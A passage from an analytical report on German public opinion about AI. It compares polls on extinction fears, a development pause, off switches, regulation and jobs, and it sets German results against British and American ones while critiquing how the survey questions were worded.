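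Another survey shows how much the answers depend on the question. In April 2026 the polling institute Infratest dimap interviewed 1,316 eligible voters for the public broadcaster ARD. According to *Survey shows Germans divided over AI's impact on future*, a dpa news agency report published by The Star, 38 percent expected AI to make life better over the next five years and 45 percent expected it to make life worse. Weeks earlier, 69 percent had told Bitkom that AI was an opportunity. No event in those weeks plausibly explains the gap. The more likely reason is that people can call AI an opportunity and still expect it to be missed, whereas ARD asked what they thought would happen.

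Answers to two questions asked at nearly the same time differed by 31 points, more than twice the drop between spring and November. A change of wording could therefore account for the whole drop, though this doesn't prove that it did. Bitkom could find out cheaply by asking a random half of its next sample the old question and the other half the new one. The difference between the halves would measure the effect of the wording, and comparing the answers to the old question with those from spring would show whether opinion had changed.

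### Where catastrophe ranks among other worries

Data protection was not the leading worry in spring 2026. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) compares the answers with those of the year before. Respondents could name as many worries as they liked:

| Worry | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation that is hard to recognise | not asked | 50% |
| Too few rules and controls for AI | 52% | 50% |
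| AI gets too much power | 44% | 49% |
| My personal data is not safe | 49% | 43% |
| AI is often opaque | 51% | 42% |
| AI gives wrong results | 38% | 41% |
| AI manipulates me | 34% | 27% |
| Using AI makes me stupid | 18% | 24% |
| AI discriminates against people | 20% | 18% |
| No worries | 5% | 11% |

In 2025, worry about data security was 5 points more common among Germans than the fear that AI is getting too much power. A year later it was 6 points less common. More than four in ten still worried about their data, but at least as many now worried about how powerful AI was becoming. Figures from before the warnings of autumn 2026 therefore already contradict the claim that Germans fear for their data but not about losing control.

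However, people who said that AI is getting too much power did not necessarily fear extinction. They may have been thinking of a machine nobody can switch off, or of a bank that lets software decide on loans. Some probably meant the companies that own AI. The list included neither extinction nor any other catastrophe, so it can't show where such a fear would have ranked.

A reader also cannot simply add the 49 percent from November to the table, because people respond differently to a list of worries than to individual statements. Half of Bitkom's respondents named misinformation as a worry, for example, while 90 percent in the ARD poll saw a high or very high risk that people would be unable to tell real news from fake. People more readily rate a risk as high than name it as a worry of their own. If Bitkom had put extinction on its list in spring, fewer than 49 percent might have chosen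 it.

The ARD poll measured several risks on the same scale, so it is better suited to ranking them:

| Risk | Very high | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked images and videos of people | 53% | 38% | 91% |
| Real and fake news hard to tell apart | 47% | 43% | 90% |
| Job losses | 17% | 47% | 64% |

Deepfakes had been in the news for weeks because of a television presenter's allegations against her former partner, and the coverage may have raised the top figure. Nearly two thirds saw a considerable risk to jobs, but only one in six considered it very high. Bitkom's figure for extinction does not separate degrees of concern, so it combines people who are very afraid with people who are only slightly uneasy.

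Germans also worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In Bitkom's spring survey, only 22 percent of the 550 employed respondents named possibly losing their job as a disadvantage of AI at work. Many more said it was unclear who is responsible for mistakes (62 percent) or where the data goes (59 percent), and 55 percent disliked having less contact with other people. Data protection ranks much higher when people are asked about a particular workplace, where they can picture who might read what they type. Those who see privacy as the main German concern may be thinking of such settings.

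Misuse of AI by other people is among the fears shared by the largest majorities, as in the Forsa survey on AI and democracy that *Umfrage* reported in September 2026. acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026) finds that Germans feel more threatened by digital attacks and AI-based fraud than by violent crime or natural disasters. A pensioner who has had a call from a cloned voice asking for money can fear AI without having thought about superintelligence. Such experiences may be one reason why far more people fear the misuse of AI than fear AI acting on its own.

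Fewer people now agree that technology can overcome every challenge, according to acatech's long-running questions about technology in general. This is not evidence of a growing fear of catastrophe, because people can stop believing that technology can solve everything without starting to see it as a threat.

Wanting a world without AI is not good evidence of fearing a catastrophe either. In Bitkom's *KI macht Spaß* (2026), 42 percent of respondents said they would rather live in a world without AI, including 58 percent of those who don't use it and 32 percent of those who do. Since 77 percent of users said they enjoy AI, at least 9 percent of users enjoy it but would rather live in a world without it. They may feel about AI the way some people feel about their smartphones, which doesn't involve fearing a catastrophe.

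Many people who would prefer a world without AI may dislike having to keep up with it rather than fear a catastrophe. In the same survey, 40 percent of all respondents felt left behind by AI and 39 percent felt overwhelmed by it, and both feelings were more than twice as common among non-users as among users. Only 13 percent of non-users gave opposition in principle as a reason for not using AI.

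### How likely people think it is, and how often it occurs to them

None of these figures measures how probable Germans consider a catastrophe. A pollster could ask people to rate the chance of human extinction through AI this century from 0 to 100 percent. The answers would distinguish someone who puts the chance at 1 percent from someone who puts it at 60, although both may say they are afraid. But people who have never considered the matter often answer "50" to mean that they don't know, and few have a feel for the difference between 1 percent and one in a million. A pollster could check for these problems by also asking about the chance of a nuclear war or a pandemic worse than Covid-19, and by offering "don't know" as an answer.

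Germans expect AI to affect society soon, which may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. In Bitkom's surveys, the share who said that AI was already noticeably changing society rose from 24 percent in 2020 to 28 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2025 and 42 percent in spring 2026. Between 2025 and spring 2026, the share who expected no noticeable change for at least ten years fell from 16 to 6 percent. These answers don't measure fear, because Bitkom asked about changes for better or worse. But they show that few Germans still think AI's effects are far off, as they might have in 2020 when they were asked about machines ruling the world.

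An open question comes closer to showing how often the fear occurs to people. Kieslich and colleagues evaluated answers to one from 2020 and 2021. Control was the most common ethical issue named, but only about 6 percent of respondents named any ethical issue, so at most about 6 percent named control. In the same period, 46 percent told Bitkom that they feared losing their say to machines.

The two figures are compatible because people can sincerely fear something they rarely think about. In 2020 and 2021, many Germans expressed worries about control when an interviewer raised them, but few mentioned them unprompted. Researchers would have to repeat the open question to find out whether the events of autumn 2026 changed this. If 10 or 15 percent of Germans now named extinction or loss of control without a prompt, that would be stronger evidence of a change in public opinion than another survey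 in which half agree that AI could wipe out humanity.

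## What rules Germans want and what they would give up for them

Many Germans rarely think about the dangers of AI, but large majorities support almost every rule that interviewers suggest. But in 2025 a majority also wanted looser regulation, and a few months earlier most Germans had never heard of the EU AI Act. People can also easily support a rule when the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up for it.

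### Worldwide rules

In a Forsa survey of 1,000 people on 9 and 12 October 2026, 70 percent called worldwide rules for the use of AI very important, 19 percent important and 9 percent unimportant, according to *Umfrage*, a dpa news agency report in the newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The foreign affairs journal Internationale Politik commissioned the survey.

Most young people also want worldwide rules, though they seem to find them less urgent than older people do. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, 47 percent called such rules very important and another 38 percent called them important, for a total of 85 percent. The share who called them very important was 70 percent among those aged 30 to 44, 79 percent among those aged 45 to 59 and 77 percent among those aged 60 and over.

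Answers also differed by education. The rules were very important to 79 percent of people with the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate that qualifies Germans for university, but to only 61 percent of those with the most basic certificate. Age can't explain this gap, because younger Germans are more likely to have the Abitur but less likely to call the rules very important. The gap is probably even wider among people of the same age. This suggests that the demand for rules isn't simply a fear of the unfamiliar, which might be more common among people with little education.

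Forsa's question did not specify what the rules would contain, so respondents may have had different ones in mind, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, labels on fake videos or a treaty against superintelligence. They could also call worldwide rules very important while believing that the United States and China will never agree on any.

### A pause if experts have grave doubts

YouGov asked a more specific question for Süddeutsche Zeitung Dossier, surveying 2,161 eligible voters from 11 to 14 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung*, 64 percent supported a temporary halt to the development of especially powerful AI if experts have grave doubts that the risks can be controlled. Twenty percent did not support it, and 17 percent did not know. Support tended to be higher in older age groups,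 and men opposed a halt more often than women (24 versus 16 percent).

The condition in the question makes it easy to support a pause. Respondents had to imagine that experts already had serious doubts, so they did not have to judge whether AI is dangerous, and opposing a pause meant carrying on against expert advice. Someone who thinks most experts are not worried about AI could support the pause and expect it never to be needed.

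The 64 percent therefore can't be read as the share of Germans who wanted a pause that September. A rough estimate would be

support for a pause now = 64 percent × share of supporters who think the condition is met

If three quarters of the supporters thought that experts had grave doubts, 48 percent of voters would have wanted an immediate pause. For a majority of voters to want one, more than 78 percent of the supporters would have had to think so. The share may well have been that high, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had just called for slower development. YouGov could have found out by also asking respondents whether they thought experts had such doubts.

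The condition also has advantages, because it brings YouGov's question close to what supporters of a slowdown propose. Those supporters, such as Stuart Russell, want developers to wait until scientists are convinced that a system is safe. The result is good evidence that most Germans think expert doubts should be enough to stop development, though one in five voters would continue even then.

German researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so a government would still have to decide whose doubts count. YouGov's question, as the news report gives it, also didn't specify who would pause. Germany has no leading AI company, so a pause in Germany alone would achieve little. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had included "even if China continues".

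### Party differences

Both surveys compared supporters of different parties:

| Party | Worldwide rules very important | Worldwide rules unimportant | Support a pause under the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 93% | 2% | 72% |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | – | 1% | 70% |
| The Left | – | 4% | 67% |
| Conservatives (CDU/CSU) | – | 1% | 63% |
| Alternative for Germany (AfD) | 49% | 26% | 61% |

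Voters of the different parties hold similar views on the pause. If YouGov's sample matched the 2025 federal election, it contained about 200 Green voters and 370 voters of the far-right AfD. With groups of that size, a gap of more than about 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The 11-point gap between Green and AfD voters is therefore probably real, but the 2-point gap between conservative and AfD voters could easily be due to chance.

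Opposition to worldwide AI rules was many times higher among AfD supporters than among supporters of any other party. A clear majority of AfD supporters still favoured such rules, including 22 percent who called them important. If one in five respondents supported the AfD, they would account for about 5 percentage points of the 9 percent of respondents who considered worldwide rules unimportant.

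AfD supporters may object more to the word "worldwide" than to rules for AI. They were nearly as willing as conservative voters to stop the development of powerful AI, and their party opposes giving more power to international organisations. Forsa could test this by asking half of them about worldwide rules and half about German ones.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government has argued for lighter rules, but supporters of the governing parties want strong ones. Only 1 percent of conservative and Social Democratic supporters considered worldwide rules unimportant, and more than 60 percent of each party's voters would accept a pause. The government can reply that lighter rules for German industry are compatible with a treaty on the most dangerous systems.

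### Off switches, powerful models and deepfakes

In the November 2026 survey that found widespread fear of extinction, 92 percent of respondents wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems and 85 percent wanted stricter rules for especially powerful AI, as IT Finanzmagazin reported. Support for the off switch was above 90 percent in every age group, according to manage it.

This support does not depend on fear of extinction. Since 51 percent of respondents did not express that fear, at least 43 percent of all respondents wanted an off switch without expressing it. Among people under 30, at least 56 percent did. Most supporters of stricter rules for powerful AI also saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity, as at least 41 percent of all respondents held both views.

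IT Finanzmagazin illustrated its article with a hand pressing a large red button, like the off switch on an escalator or factory machine. An off switch for AI is harder to put into practice. A company can cut the power to a model that runs only in its own data centre, but nobody can switch off every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Someone also has to notice the danger in time and have the authority to act. Switching off AI that a hospital or power grid relies on could itself cause harm.

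The EU AI Act contains a narrower version of the idea, requiring that people who supervise a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. In 2025, Germany and France asked the EU to delay this and other requirements for high-risk uses. The 92 percent result shows that Germans want people to have the last word, but politicians could respond with anything from a stop button on a hiring program to international control of data centres.

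According to *manage it*, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, called Germany's new AI safety institute the right signal and said international cooperation was essential because the risks of powerful AI do not stop at national borders. On this he agrees with the large majority who told Forsa they wanted worldwide rules.

Deepfakes are a more familiar problem, and the questions about them were more concrete. In early May 2026, Forsa surveyed more than 1,000 people for Campact, a German campaign organisation. According to osna.fm's *Survey Shows German Public Demands Strict Action Against AI Deepfakes and Misinformation*, 92 percent wanted stricter supervision of companies such as Meta, TikTok and Google, and penalties if they fail to remove manipulated AI content, while 7 percent were opposed. Support was 94 percent among people aged 14 to 29, so young people are not generally lukewarm about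 AI rules.

When Forsa then asked respondents to choose between two methods, 67 percent said platforms should stop people from uploading manipulated content, while 29 percent thought it was enough to check published content once someone has reported it. Women supported blocking uploads more often than men (74 versus 60 percent). Overall support for blocking uploads was 25 points lower than support for holding companies responsible.

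Support might fall further if people considered the disadvantages. To block deepfakes, a platform has to scan every upload automatically, and its software will sometimes mistake satire or a genuine recording for a forgery. In March 2019, tens of thousands of Germans demonstrated against an EU copyright reform because they feared it would lead to such upload filters. Campact wants higher fines and compulsory checks for highly realistic manipulations, so it had little reason to remind respondents of that dispute.

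### Looser rules for a stronger economy

The best evidence that Germans do not simply want strict AI rules comes from an older survey. From mid-March to mid-April 2025, Bitkom asked 1,005 people what the incoming federal government should do about AI. Of these, 56 percent wanted it to loosen AI regulation to make Germany more competitive, and 53 percent wanted AI to be a focus of economic policy (Bitkom, *KI-Nutzung boomt*, 2025).

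That same spring, 52 percent told Bitkom they worried about too few rules and controls for AI. If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 8 percent both wanted looser regulation and worried about too little regulation. Some of them may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, since the question about loosening included a reason to agree.

Others may have had different companies in mind, since someone can consistently want less paperwork for a German machine builder and more control over OpenAI. This could also explain why 56 percent wanted looser rules in 2025 and 85 percent wanted stricter ones in November 2026, since the later question was only about especially powerful AI. A government could satisfy both majorities by reducing reporting duties for ordinary companies and tightening supervision of the few developers of especially powerful AI.

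Opinion may also have shifted after the security incidents and warnings of 2026, but the two questions are too different to measure a shift. The share of people who worried about too few rules and controls hardly changed between spring 2025 and spring 2026, so any shift probably came later.

Even among German companies, only 37 percent agreed when Bitkom (2025) asked whether Europe should go without new AI rules for ten years to strengthen its economy, an idea American politicians were discussing for their own country in 2025. In the same results, 56 percent said the EU AI Act had more disadvantages than advantages for German business. Many of the companies that dislike the law apparently still think Europe will need new rules.

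### A law that most people did not know

Most Germans who wanted either more or less regulation in 2025 probably knew little about the existing rules. A Forsa survey of 1,001 people for the TÜV association, published in late 2024, found that 72 percent had never heard of the EU AI Act, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. The association's chief executive, Joachim Bühler, wanted the law implemented quickly "despite the current government crisis". Olaf Scholz's coalition had collapsed that November.

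Forsa also asked how much people trusted German and European policymakers to limit AI's possible harms through laws. Forty-five percent had little trust and 23 percent had none. The Decoder concluded that this reflects a general distrust of politicians, since so few people knew the main law. That is plausible, but people could also have thought that AI changes too fast for any parliament to keep up. Comparing their answers with their trust in policymakers on other subjects, such as pensions or migration, would help tell these explanations apart.

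Most people wanted rules despite their low trust. The Decoder's *Majority of Germans use AI, but skepticism remains high*, which appears to cover the same TÜV study, reports that 90 percent wanted compulsory labels for AI-generated content and 83 percent considered independent safety tests important. The second result suits the TÜV association's interests, but it also suggests that people who doubt politicians might trust engineers who run safety tests.

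The EU AI Act already contained labelling duties, including one for deepfakes. Many respondents therefore wanted a rule that the EU had adopted a few months earlier without their noticing. Not knowing about the Act doesn't make their wish for labels less sincere, but it makes the law easier to weaken. When EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to relax and postpone some duties for industry, few voters could have objected unless awareness had grown considerably since 2024.

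### What people would give up

In most of these surveys, respondents could support a rule without accepting a higher price, fewer jobs or later access to an American AI model.

acatech gives a reason to expect that support would shrink if they did. Its 2026 survey found that Germans want the state to invest more in security, but that few would give up other public services for it or spend their own money on precautions. That concerned security in general, from cyberattacks to crime. A rule for AI might be more popular because companies would bear the direct cost, although they could pass it on to customers.

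A concrete cost can change a debate, as happened with German climate policy. Many Germans had long supported climate protection in principle, but the government's 2023 plan to require mostly renewable energy in new heating systems caused a bitter dispute over what homeowners would have to pay. AI rules have not yet imposed a comparable cost on households.

Price matters more to people choosing an AI than a 2025 Bitkom ranking suggests. When Bitkom asked what decides which AI people choose, trust in the provider came first with 62 percent, followed by the provider's country of origin (48 percent) and the quality of the results (39 percent). Cost came last with 19 percent. But 26 percent of those already using generative AI said they did not use it more often because it was too expensive. Cost may have ranked low because many people were comparing free versions.

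The ranking also exaggerates how much origin matters. Only 41 percent said they would use a provider from the United States, yet 43 percent already used ChatGPT. Some respondents were evidently using an American provider even though they had not said they would.

Strict rules could worsen this conflict. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after releasing it in Britain and the United States, because the Irish data protection authority had questions about it. A German who wants stricter rules for powerful AI may have to wait longer for the best models or rely on a weaker European one. Waiting would be a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe, but a noticeable one for someone who uses a chatbot at work every day and doubts the catastrophe will happen.

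Concern about jobs would probably test support for a pause the most. Respondents to acatech's survey rated the importance of job security at 8.7 out of 10 on average, just behind domestic security. Supporters of a pause could argue that it would protect jobs from automation, and opponents that it would lead to job losses at companies that need AI to compete. Mentioning only one of these arguments in a poll question would largely determine the result.

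People seem willing to sacrifice some convenience for control. IT Finanzmagazin cites a study by the consultancy Sopra Steria in which 94 percent of customers in Europe wanted to approve every bank transaction personally before an AI agent carries it out. Doing so would remove much of the benefit of having an agent. But most of these customers had not yet used one when they answered, and they might tire of approving every electricity bill. acatech's *TechnikRadar 2025* (2025) asked people how important convenience, data protection and independence are to them. Such ratings are hard to interpret unless respondents have to choose, because they can otherwise call all three important.

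Researchers can measure such choices with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent sees two imaginary AI assistants and picks one. A computer varies their features at random, such as the monthly price, the provider's country and whether an independent body has tested the product. After thousands of choices, the researchers can calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick an assistant. Suppose that independent testing raises it by 12 percentage points and every additional 5 euros a month lowers it by 8 points. Then

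value of testing = 12 / 8 × 5 euros = 7.50 euros a month

The same method works for policies. Respondents could choose between a pause that delays a cancer drug and faster development with a higher risk of losing control of AI, or between a German AI model with fewer safety tests and an American one with more. Their answers would still be hypothetical, but would show which goal they put first when they can't have both.

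Some Germans may also support a pause without expecting it to work. In acatech's survey, 67 percent agreed that nobody can stop technical progress. Yet 43 percent rejected the statement that progress must not be limited, and only about a quarter agreed with it. Many Germans apparently think it is acceptable to restrict technology but doubt that it is possible. People who expect a pause to fail have little reason to think about what they would give up for it.

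### Whether AI affects how people vote

AI could influence an election because voters care about AI policy, or because someone uses AI to deceive them. According to The Decoder, 87 percent of respondents in the TÜV study feared that fake images and videos could manipulate voters. The figure doesn't measure whether a deepfake has ever changed a German election result.

AI policy can affect votes only if people see a difference between the parties on it and care enough for it to outweigh other subjects. The surveys show little sign of either. A pause has majority support among the voters of all five parties, so a party that adopted it would please many people without clearly setting itself apart. Before ChatGPT's release, slightly more than half of Germans said that no AI issue had recently concerned them, though the share may be much lower now.

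A subject can decide elections even when voters broadly agree on it. The American political scientist Donald Stokes called subjects on which voters share a goal "valence issues". Nearly everyone wants less crime, for example, so parties compete over who can achieve it. AI safety could become such an issue in Germany, particularly after a serious accident. But two thirds of people have little or no trust in AI policy, so a party would first have to convince them that it understands the subject.

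The conservatives may have the most to lose, because a large share of their voters would support a pause while their chancellor calls for speed. For now, those voters can easily overlook the difference, since most chose the party for other reasons, such as migration or the economy. Pollsters regularly ask Germans to name the country's most important problems without giving them a list. If AI became a common answer, that would give politicians a much stronger reason to act than another survey in which nine out of ten people want an off switch.

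## Whether Germans differ from the British and Americans

Large majorities of Germans want strict AI rules and an off switch. But in surveys from 2025 and 2026 that asked people in several countries the same questions, Germans were mostly less worried about AI than Britons and Americans, and less insistent on regulation. The results on human extinction are too coarse to show a clear difference.

### Whether Germans are unusually open to AI

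According to *AI in Germany*, the trade website Ecommerce Germany's summary of a YouGov survey, Germans are among the most open-minded people in the West about AI, but YouGov's own figures support a weaker claim.

English, Posthofen and colleagues combined several YouGov polls for their research paper, using answers from almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, most of them from September and December 2025. Their figures on extinction and on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks come from a smaller poll in nine countries in August 2025, the one Ecommerce Germany describes. YouGov ran that poll online, questioning 2,316 people in Germany, 2,192 in Britain and 1,128 in the United States.

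Germans were more positive about AI than Britons and Americans in August. According to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 34 percent of Germans felt positive about AI and 28 percent negative, while 25 percent of Britons and Americans felt positive and 38 to 39 percent negative. But Germany ranked only fourth of nine countries in the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, with 35 percent, behind Spain (49 percent), Denmark (42 percent) and Italy (36 percent).

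By the autumn, German opinion was almost evenly split. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025), 31 percent of the 1,001 Germans interviewed between 23 September and 1 October were positive and 29 percent were negative. People in Romania, Poland and the Netherlands leaned more clearly positive. Germans are thus about average for the Western countries YouGov surveyed, and look open mainly when compared with Britons and Americans.

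### The answers side by side

Two other organisations asked how people feel about AI. Pew Research Center asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes people feel (*Topline questionnaire*, 2025). Respondents could say they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew interviewed Germans and Britons by telephone between January and April 2025, and its samples outside the United States averaged about 1,200 people per country. It asked 5,023 Americans the same question in June, and in March it had asked another 3,605 about trust in regulators.

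The polling company Ipsos (2026) asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. It interviewed about 1,000 people online in each of the larger countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States, from 20 March to 3 April 2026.

In the table below, the figures from early 2025 are Pew's, those from 2026 are Ipsos's, and the rest are YouGov's.

| Question | Interviews | Germany | Britain | United States | Germans were |
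|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | January to June 2025 | 29% | 39% | 50% | less concerned |
| Trust own country to regulate AI effectively | January to April 2025 | 70% | 57% | 44% | more trusting |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI effectively | January to April 2025 | 71% | 56% | 43% | more trusting |
| Negative about AI in general | August 2025 | 28% | 38–39% | 38–39% | less negative |
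| AI's drawbacks for society outweigh its benefits | August 2025 | 24% | 31% | 36% | less negative |
| AI will cost more jobs than it creates | August 2025 | 57% | 66% | 62% | somewhat less pessimistic |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | August 2025 | 9–16% | 9–16% | 16% | no more worried than Americans |
| Effective regulation matters more, even if it slows AI | September or December 2025 | 59% | 78% | 71% | less in favour |
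| AI products and services make me nervous | March and April 2026 | 41% | 62% | – | less nervous than Britons |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, except the 5-point difference between Germans and Americans on jobs, which is close to the margin of error.

### Why Germans seem less worried

Germans may simply be more reluctant to take sides. In Pew's survey, 53 percent said they were equally concerned and excited, compared with 46 percent of Britons and 38 percent of Americans. A reader can check for this by leaving out everyone who chose the middle answer:

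share mainly concerned = concerned / (concerned + excited)

The result is 63 percent for Germany (29/46), 75 percent for Britain (39/52) and 83 percent for the United States (50/60). The countries stay in the same order, so a preference for the middle answer doesn't explain the difference.

Age does not explain the difference either. Older people were more often concerned about AI in all three countries, but *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 35 percent of Germans aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 47 percent of Americans under 35.

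Experience with AI does not explain the countries' attitudes any better. In YouGov's autumn surveys, 37 percent of Americans, 33 percent of Germans and 23 percent of Britons used AI privately at least once a week. Yet Americans were about as negative about it as Britons. Within Germany, people who use AI are less afraid of it, but the same pattern does not hold between countries.

Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* argues instead that Europeans have had less experience of AI's downsides. For example, 63 percent of Americans thought a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in European countries. The article is based on a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the polling company Mandate. Half of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35 percent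 in continental Europe. Experience of AI's downsides may help explain American attitudes, but if British opposition to data centres is as low as elsewhere in Europe, it can't explain why Britons are nearly as negative as Americans.

Many continental Europeans were also undecided. In Germany 41 percent gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, and the figures for France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were slightly higher. English and colleagues suggest that opinion in English-speaking countries may be an early warning for the EU, because social changes have often reached continental Europe a few years later.

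Recent German results only partly fit that prediction. The share of Germans who said that AI products have more advantages than drawbacks rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 5 points in Britain, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Ipsos's data. A year later, the German share had fallen from 49 to 37 percent, erasing the gain. Excitement fell from 45 to 37 percent, but nervousness also fell, from 46 to 41 percent. If Germans were moving toward British attitudes, they would have become more nervous. AI may just have lost its novelty. Only a third of Germans said that AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives, the second-lowest share of the 32 countries.

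Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that nervousness is the main British emotion about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans, like Britons, Canadians and Australians, are more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. Americans were also the most likely of all to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

Germany's reputation for scepticism still has some basis. Ipsos also asked how comfortable people were with AI doing particular tasks, and Germany almost always ranked near the bottom. Only 32 percent of Germans were comfortable with AI diagnosing an illness, and 24 percent with AI screening job applicants. Ipsos lists Canada, France and the Netherlands as often ranking close to Germany, but does not list Britain or the United States. Germans may be warier than Britons and Americans of AI in specific roles, though less nervous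 about it in general.

A study by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne suggests the same. Euro Security's *Used but not trusted* reports that just 32 percent of Germans said they believe the information AI gives them, and that Germany did worse than other countries. The comparison is with the other countries as a whole, so it doesn't show that Germans trust AI less than Britons or Americans do.

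### Less demand for rules, more trust in regulators

When YouGov asked people to choose between effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and free development with less regulation, 59 percent of Germans chose regulation. Only Romania's figure was lower, at 55 percent, which contradicts the idea that Germans are especially keen on rules. Free development was the choice of 19 percent of Germans, 14 percent of Americans and 8 percent of Britons.

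Part of the gap arises because 22 percent of Germans said they didn't know, compared with about 15 percent in the other two countries. Among people who chose a side, 76 percent supported regulation in Germany, 84 percent in the United States and 91 percent in Britain. Germans are still the least supportive, but the gap between them and Americans shrinks from 12 points to 8.

A more favourable view of AI can't fully explain Germans' weaker support for regulation, since Spaniards like AI better than Germans do and 73 percent of them wanted effective regulation. Germans may feel less need for new rules because the EU already has an AI law, although most had not heard of it in late 2024. Their weaker support may also not be specific to AI. In the same surveys, 42 percent of Germans thought the EU's rules for social media companies were too relaxed, while 61 percent of Britons and 48 percent of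 Americans thought so of their own country's rules.

Another possible reason is trust. Seven in ten Germans told Pew that they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, and people who think the authorities are competent have less reason to demand more regulation. However, in the TÜV association's late 2024 survey, 68 percent of Germans had little or no trust in policymakers to limit AI's harms by law. Opinion is unlikely to have changed between the surveys, because Pew's interviews began only weeks after the TÜV result appeared and ended before Germany had a new government. A more likely explanation is the wording, since TÜV asked about German and European politicians, whom many people distrust, while Pew asked about Germany as a country. Pew also asked about the United States and China, which only 33 and 23 percent of Germans trusted, and Germany may have looked good by comparison.

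For comparing countries, Pew's figures are safer than the TÜV association's, because all three publics answered the same question.

Germany stands out for how strongly trust in the EU to regulate AI depends on party. Among Germans with a favourable view of the AfD, 43 percent trusted the EU to do this, compared with 78 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In Britain, the figures for Reform UK, another right-wing populist party, were 46 and 63 percent. The German gap of 35 points was the widest of the nine that Poushter and colleagues report.

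### Jobs and party differences

In YouGov's August poll, 78 percent of working Germans were unconcerned about AI's effect on their current job, compared with 72 percent of Americans in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The difference was larger for future careers, which worried 22 percent of Germans, 35 percent of Americans and a similar share of Britons. The figures for the other continental countries, which have different labour laws, were also between 21 and 28 percent, so co-determination can't be the main reason for the low German figure, though it might reassure German employees.

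Florian Stoeckel and his team found more unease with a different question. They had YouGov ask 1,057 German adults whether generative AI was a threat to their job security, an opportunity or both, according to the University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*. Twenty-six percent called it a threat, 36 percent an opportunity and 37 percent both. The 63 percent who saw at least some threat was far more than the share who told YouGov in August that they were worried, but people can think AI threatens their job in some way without worrying about it.

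Women were more likely than men to see AI as a threat to their jobs (34 versus 20 percent), and people without a degree were more likely to than graduates (31 versus 16 percent). The widest gap was between people who don't use generative AI (37 percent) and those who do (13 percent). Stoeckel's team had carried out a similar survey in Britain, where the percentages differed but the same kinds of people used AI and worried about their jobs. In both countries, people under 30 and graduates used AI most. Supporters of the AfD and Reform UK were more likely to feel threatened, while conservative voters in both countries were more likely to see an opportunity.

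Social Europe reports that up to 57 percent of progressive voters in Britain and the United States consider AI harmful, and calls left-wing hostility to AI an Anglo-American product. YouGov's figures from August 2025 partly support this. Among German Green voters, 36 percent felt positive about AI and 22 percent negative, while among American Democrats 27 percent were positive and 34 percent negative. But Republicans were more negative than Democrats, at 43 percent, so American dislike of AI was not mainly left-wing. YouGov's sample also included only about 100 Green voters, so their figures are uncertain by around 10 points.

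### Soldiers, police and AI

Jungherr's *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* tests whether Germans who value privacy reject state use of AI, as might be expected. It uses a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including Germany, Britain, the United States and China, which the research institute bidt carried out in January 2026. Respondents rated six military and six police uses on scales from 1 to 7. The military uses ranged from planning evacuation routes to destroying targets without human involvement. The police uses included live facial recognition, crime prediction and identifying suspects by merging data, the kind of search that the Federal Constitutional Court restricted in 2023.

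Jungherr concludes that many of these uses have fairly broad support and that it is too simple to describe the German public as uniformly sceptical. Support is still lower in Germany than in other countries. He thinks this may be because fewer Germans believe that technology makes a country rich, influential and secure. However, he finds no simple split between Germans and Americans on weapons that kill without human involvement.

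People who expected AI to benefit society were more likely to support its use by the army and the police. For military AI, this expectation mattered more than any other attitude Jungherr measured, including opposition in principle to autonomous weapons. For police AI, trust in institutions and concern about crime also mattered, and he argues that views on it do not simply reflect attitudes to privacy. This weakens the assumption that Germans judge AI mainly as a data protection problem, although someone who supports facial recognition at an airport may still object to it in their own street.

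### Extinction and loss of control

YouGov's August 2025 poll has the closest thing to an identical question on extinction. Respondents could pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9 and 16 percent in each of the nine countries chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", with an average of 13 percent. Nuclear war came first with an average of 61 percent, followed by climate change with 40 percent and a pandemic with 30 percent. The death of the bees was chosen by 14 percent.

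Sixteen percent of Americans named AI, the top of the range, so the German share was either the same or up to 7 points lower. A 7-point gap would be a real difference, but a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The range alone does not show whether Germans named AI more or less often than Britons.

English and colleagues infer from these results that people are unlikely to consider AI an existential threat. That goes too far, because respondents could choose only three causes. Someone who fears AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely could not also choose AI. This limit can't fully explain AI's low score, because Americans who gave an answer chose only about 2.3 causes on average, so many could have added AI but didn't.

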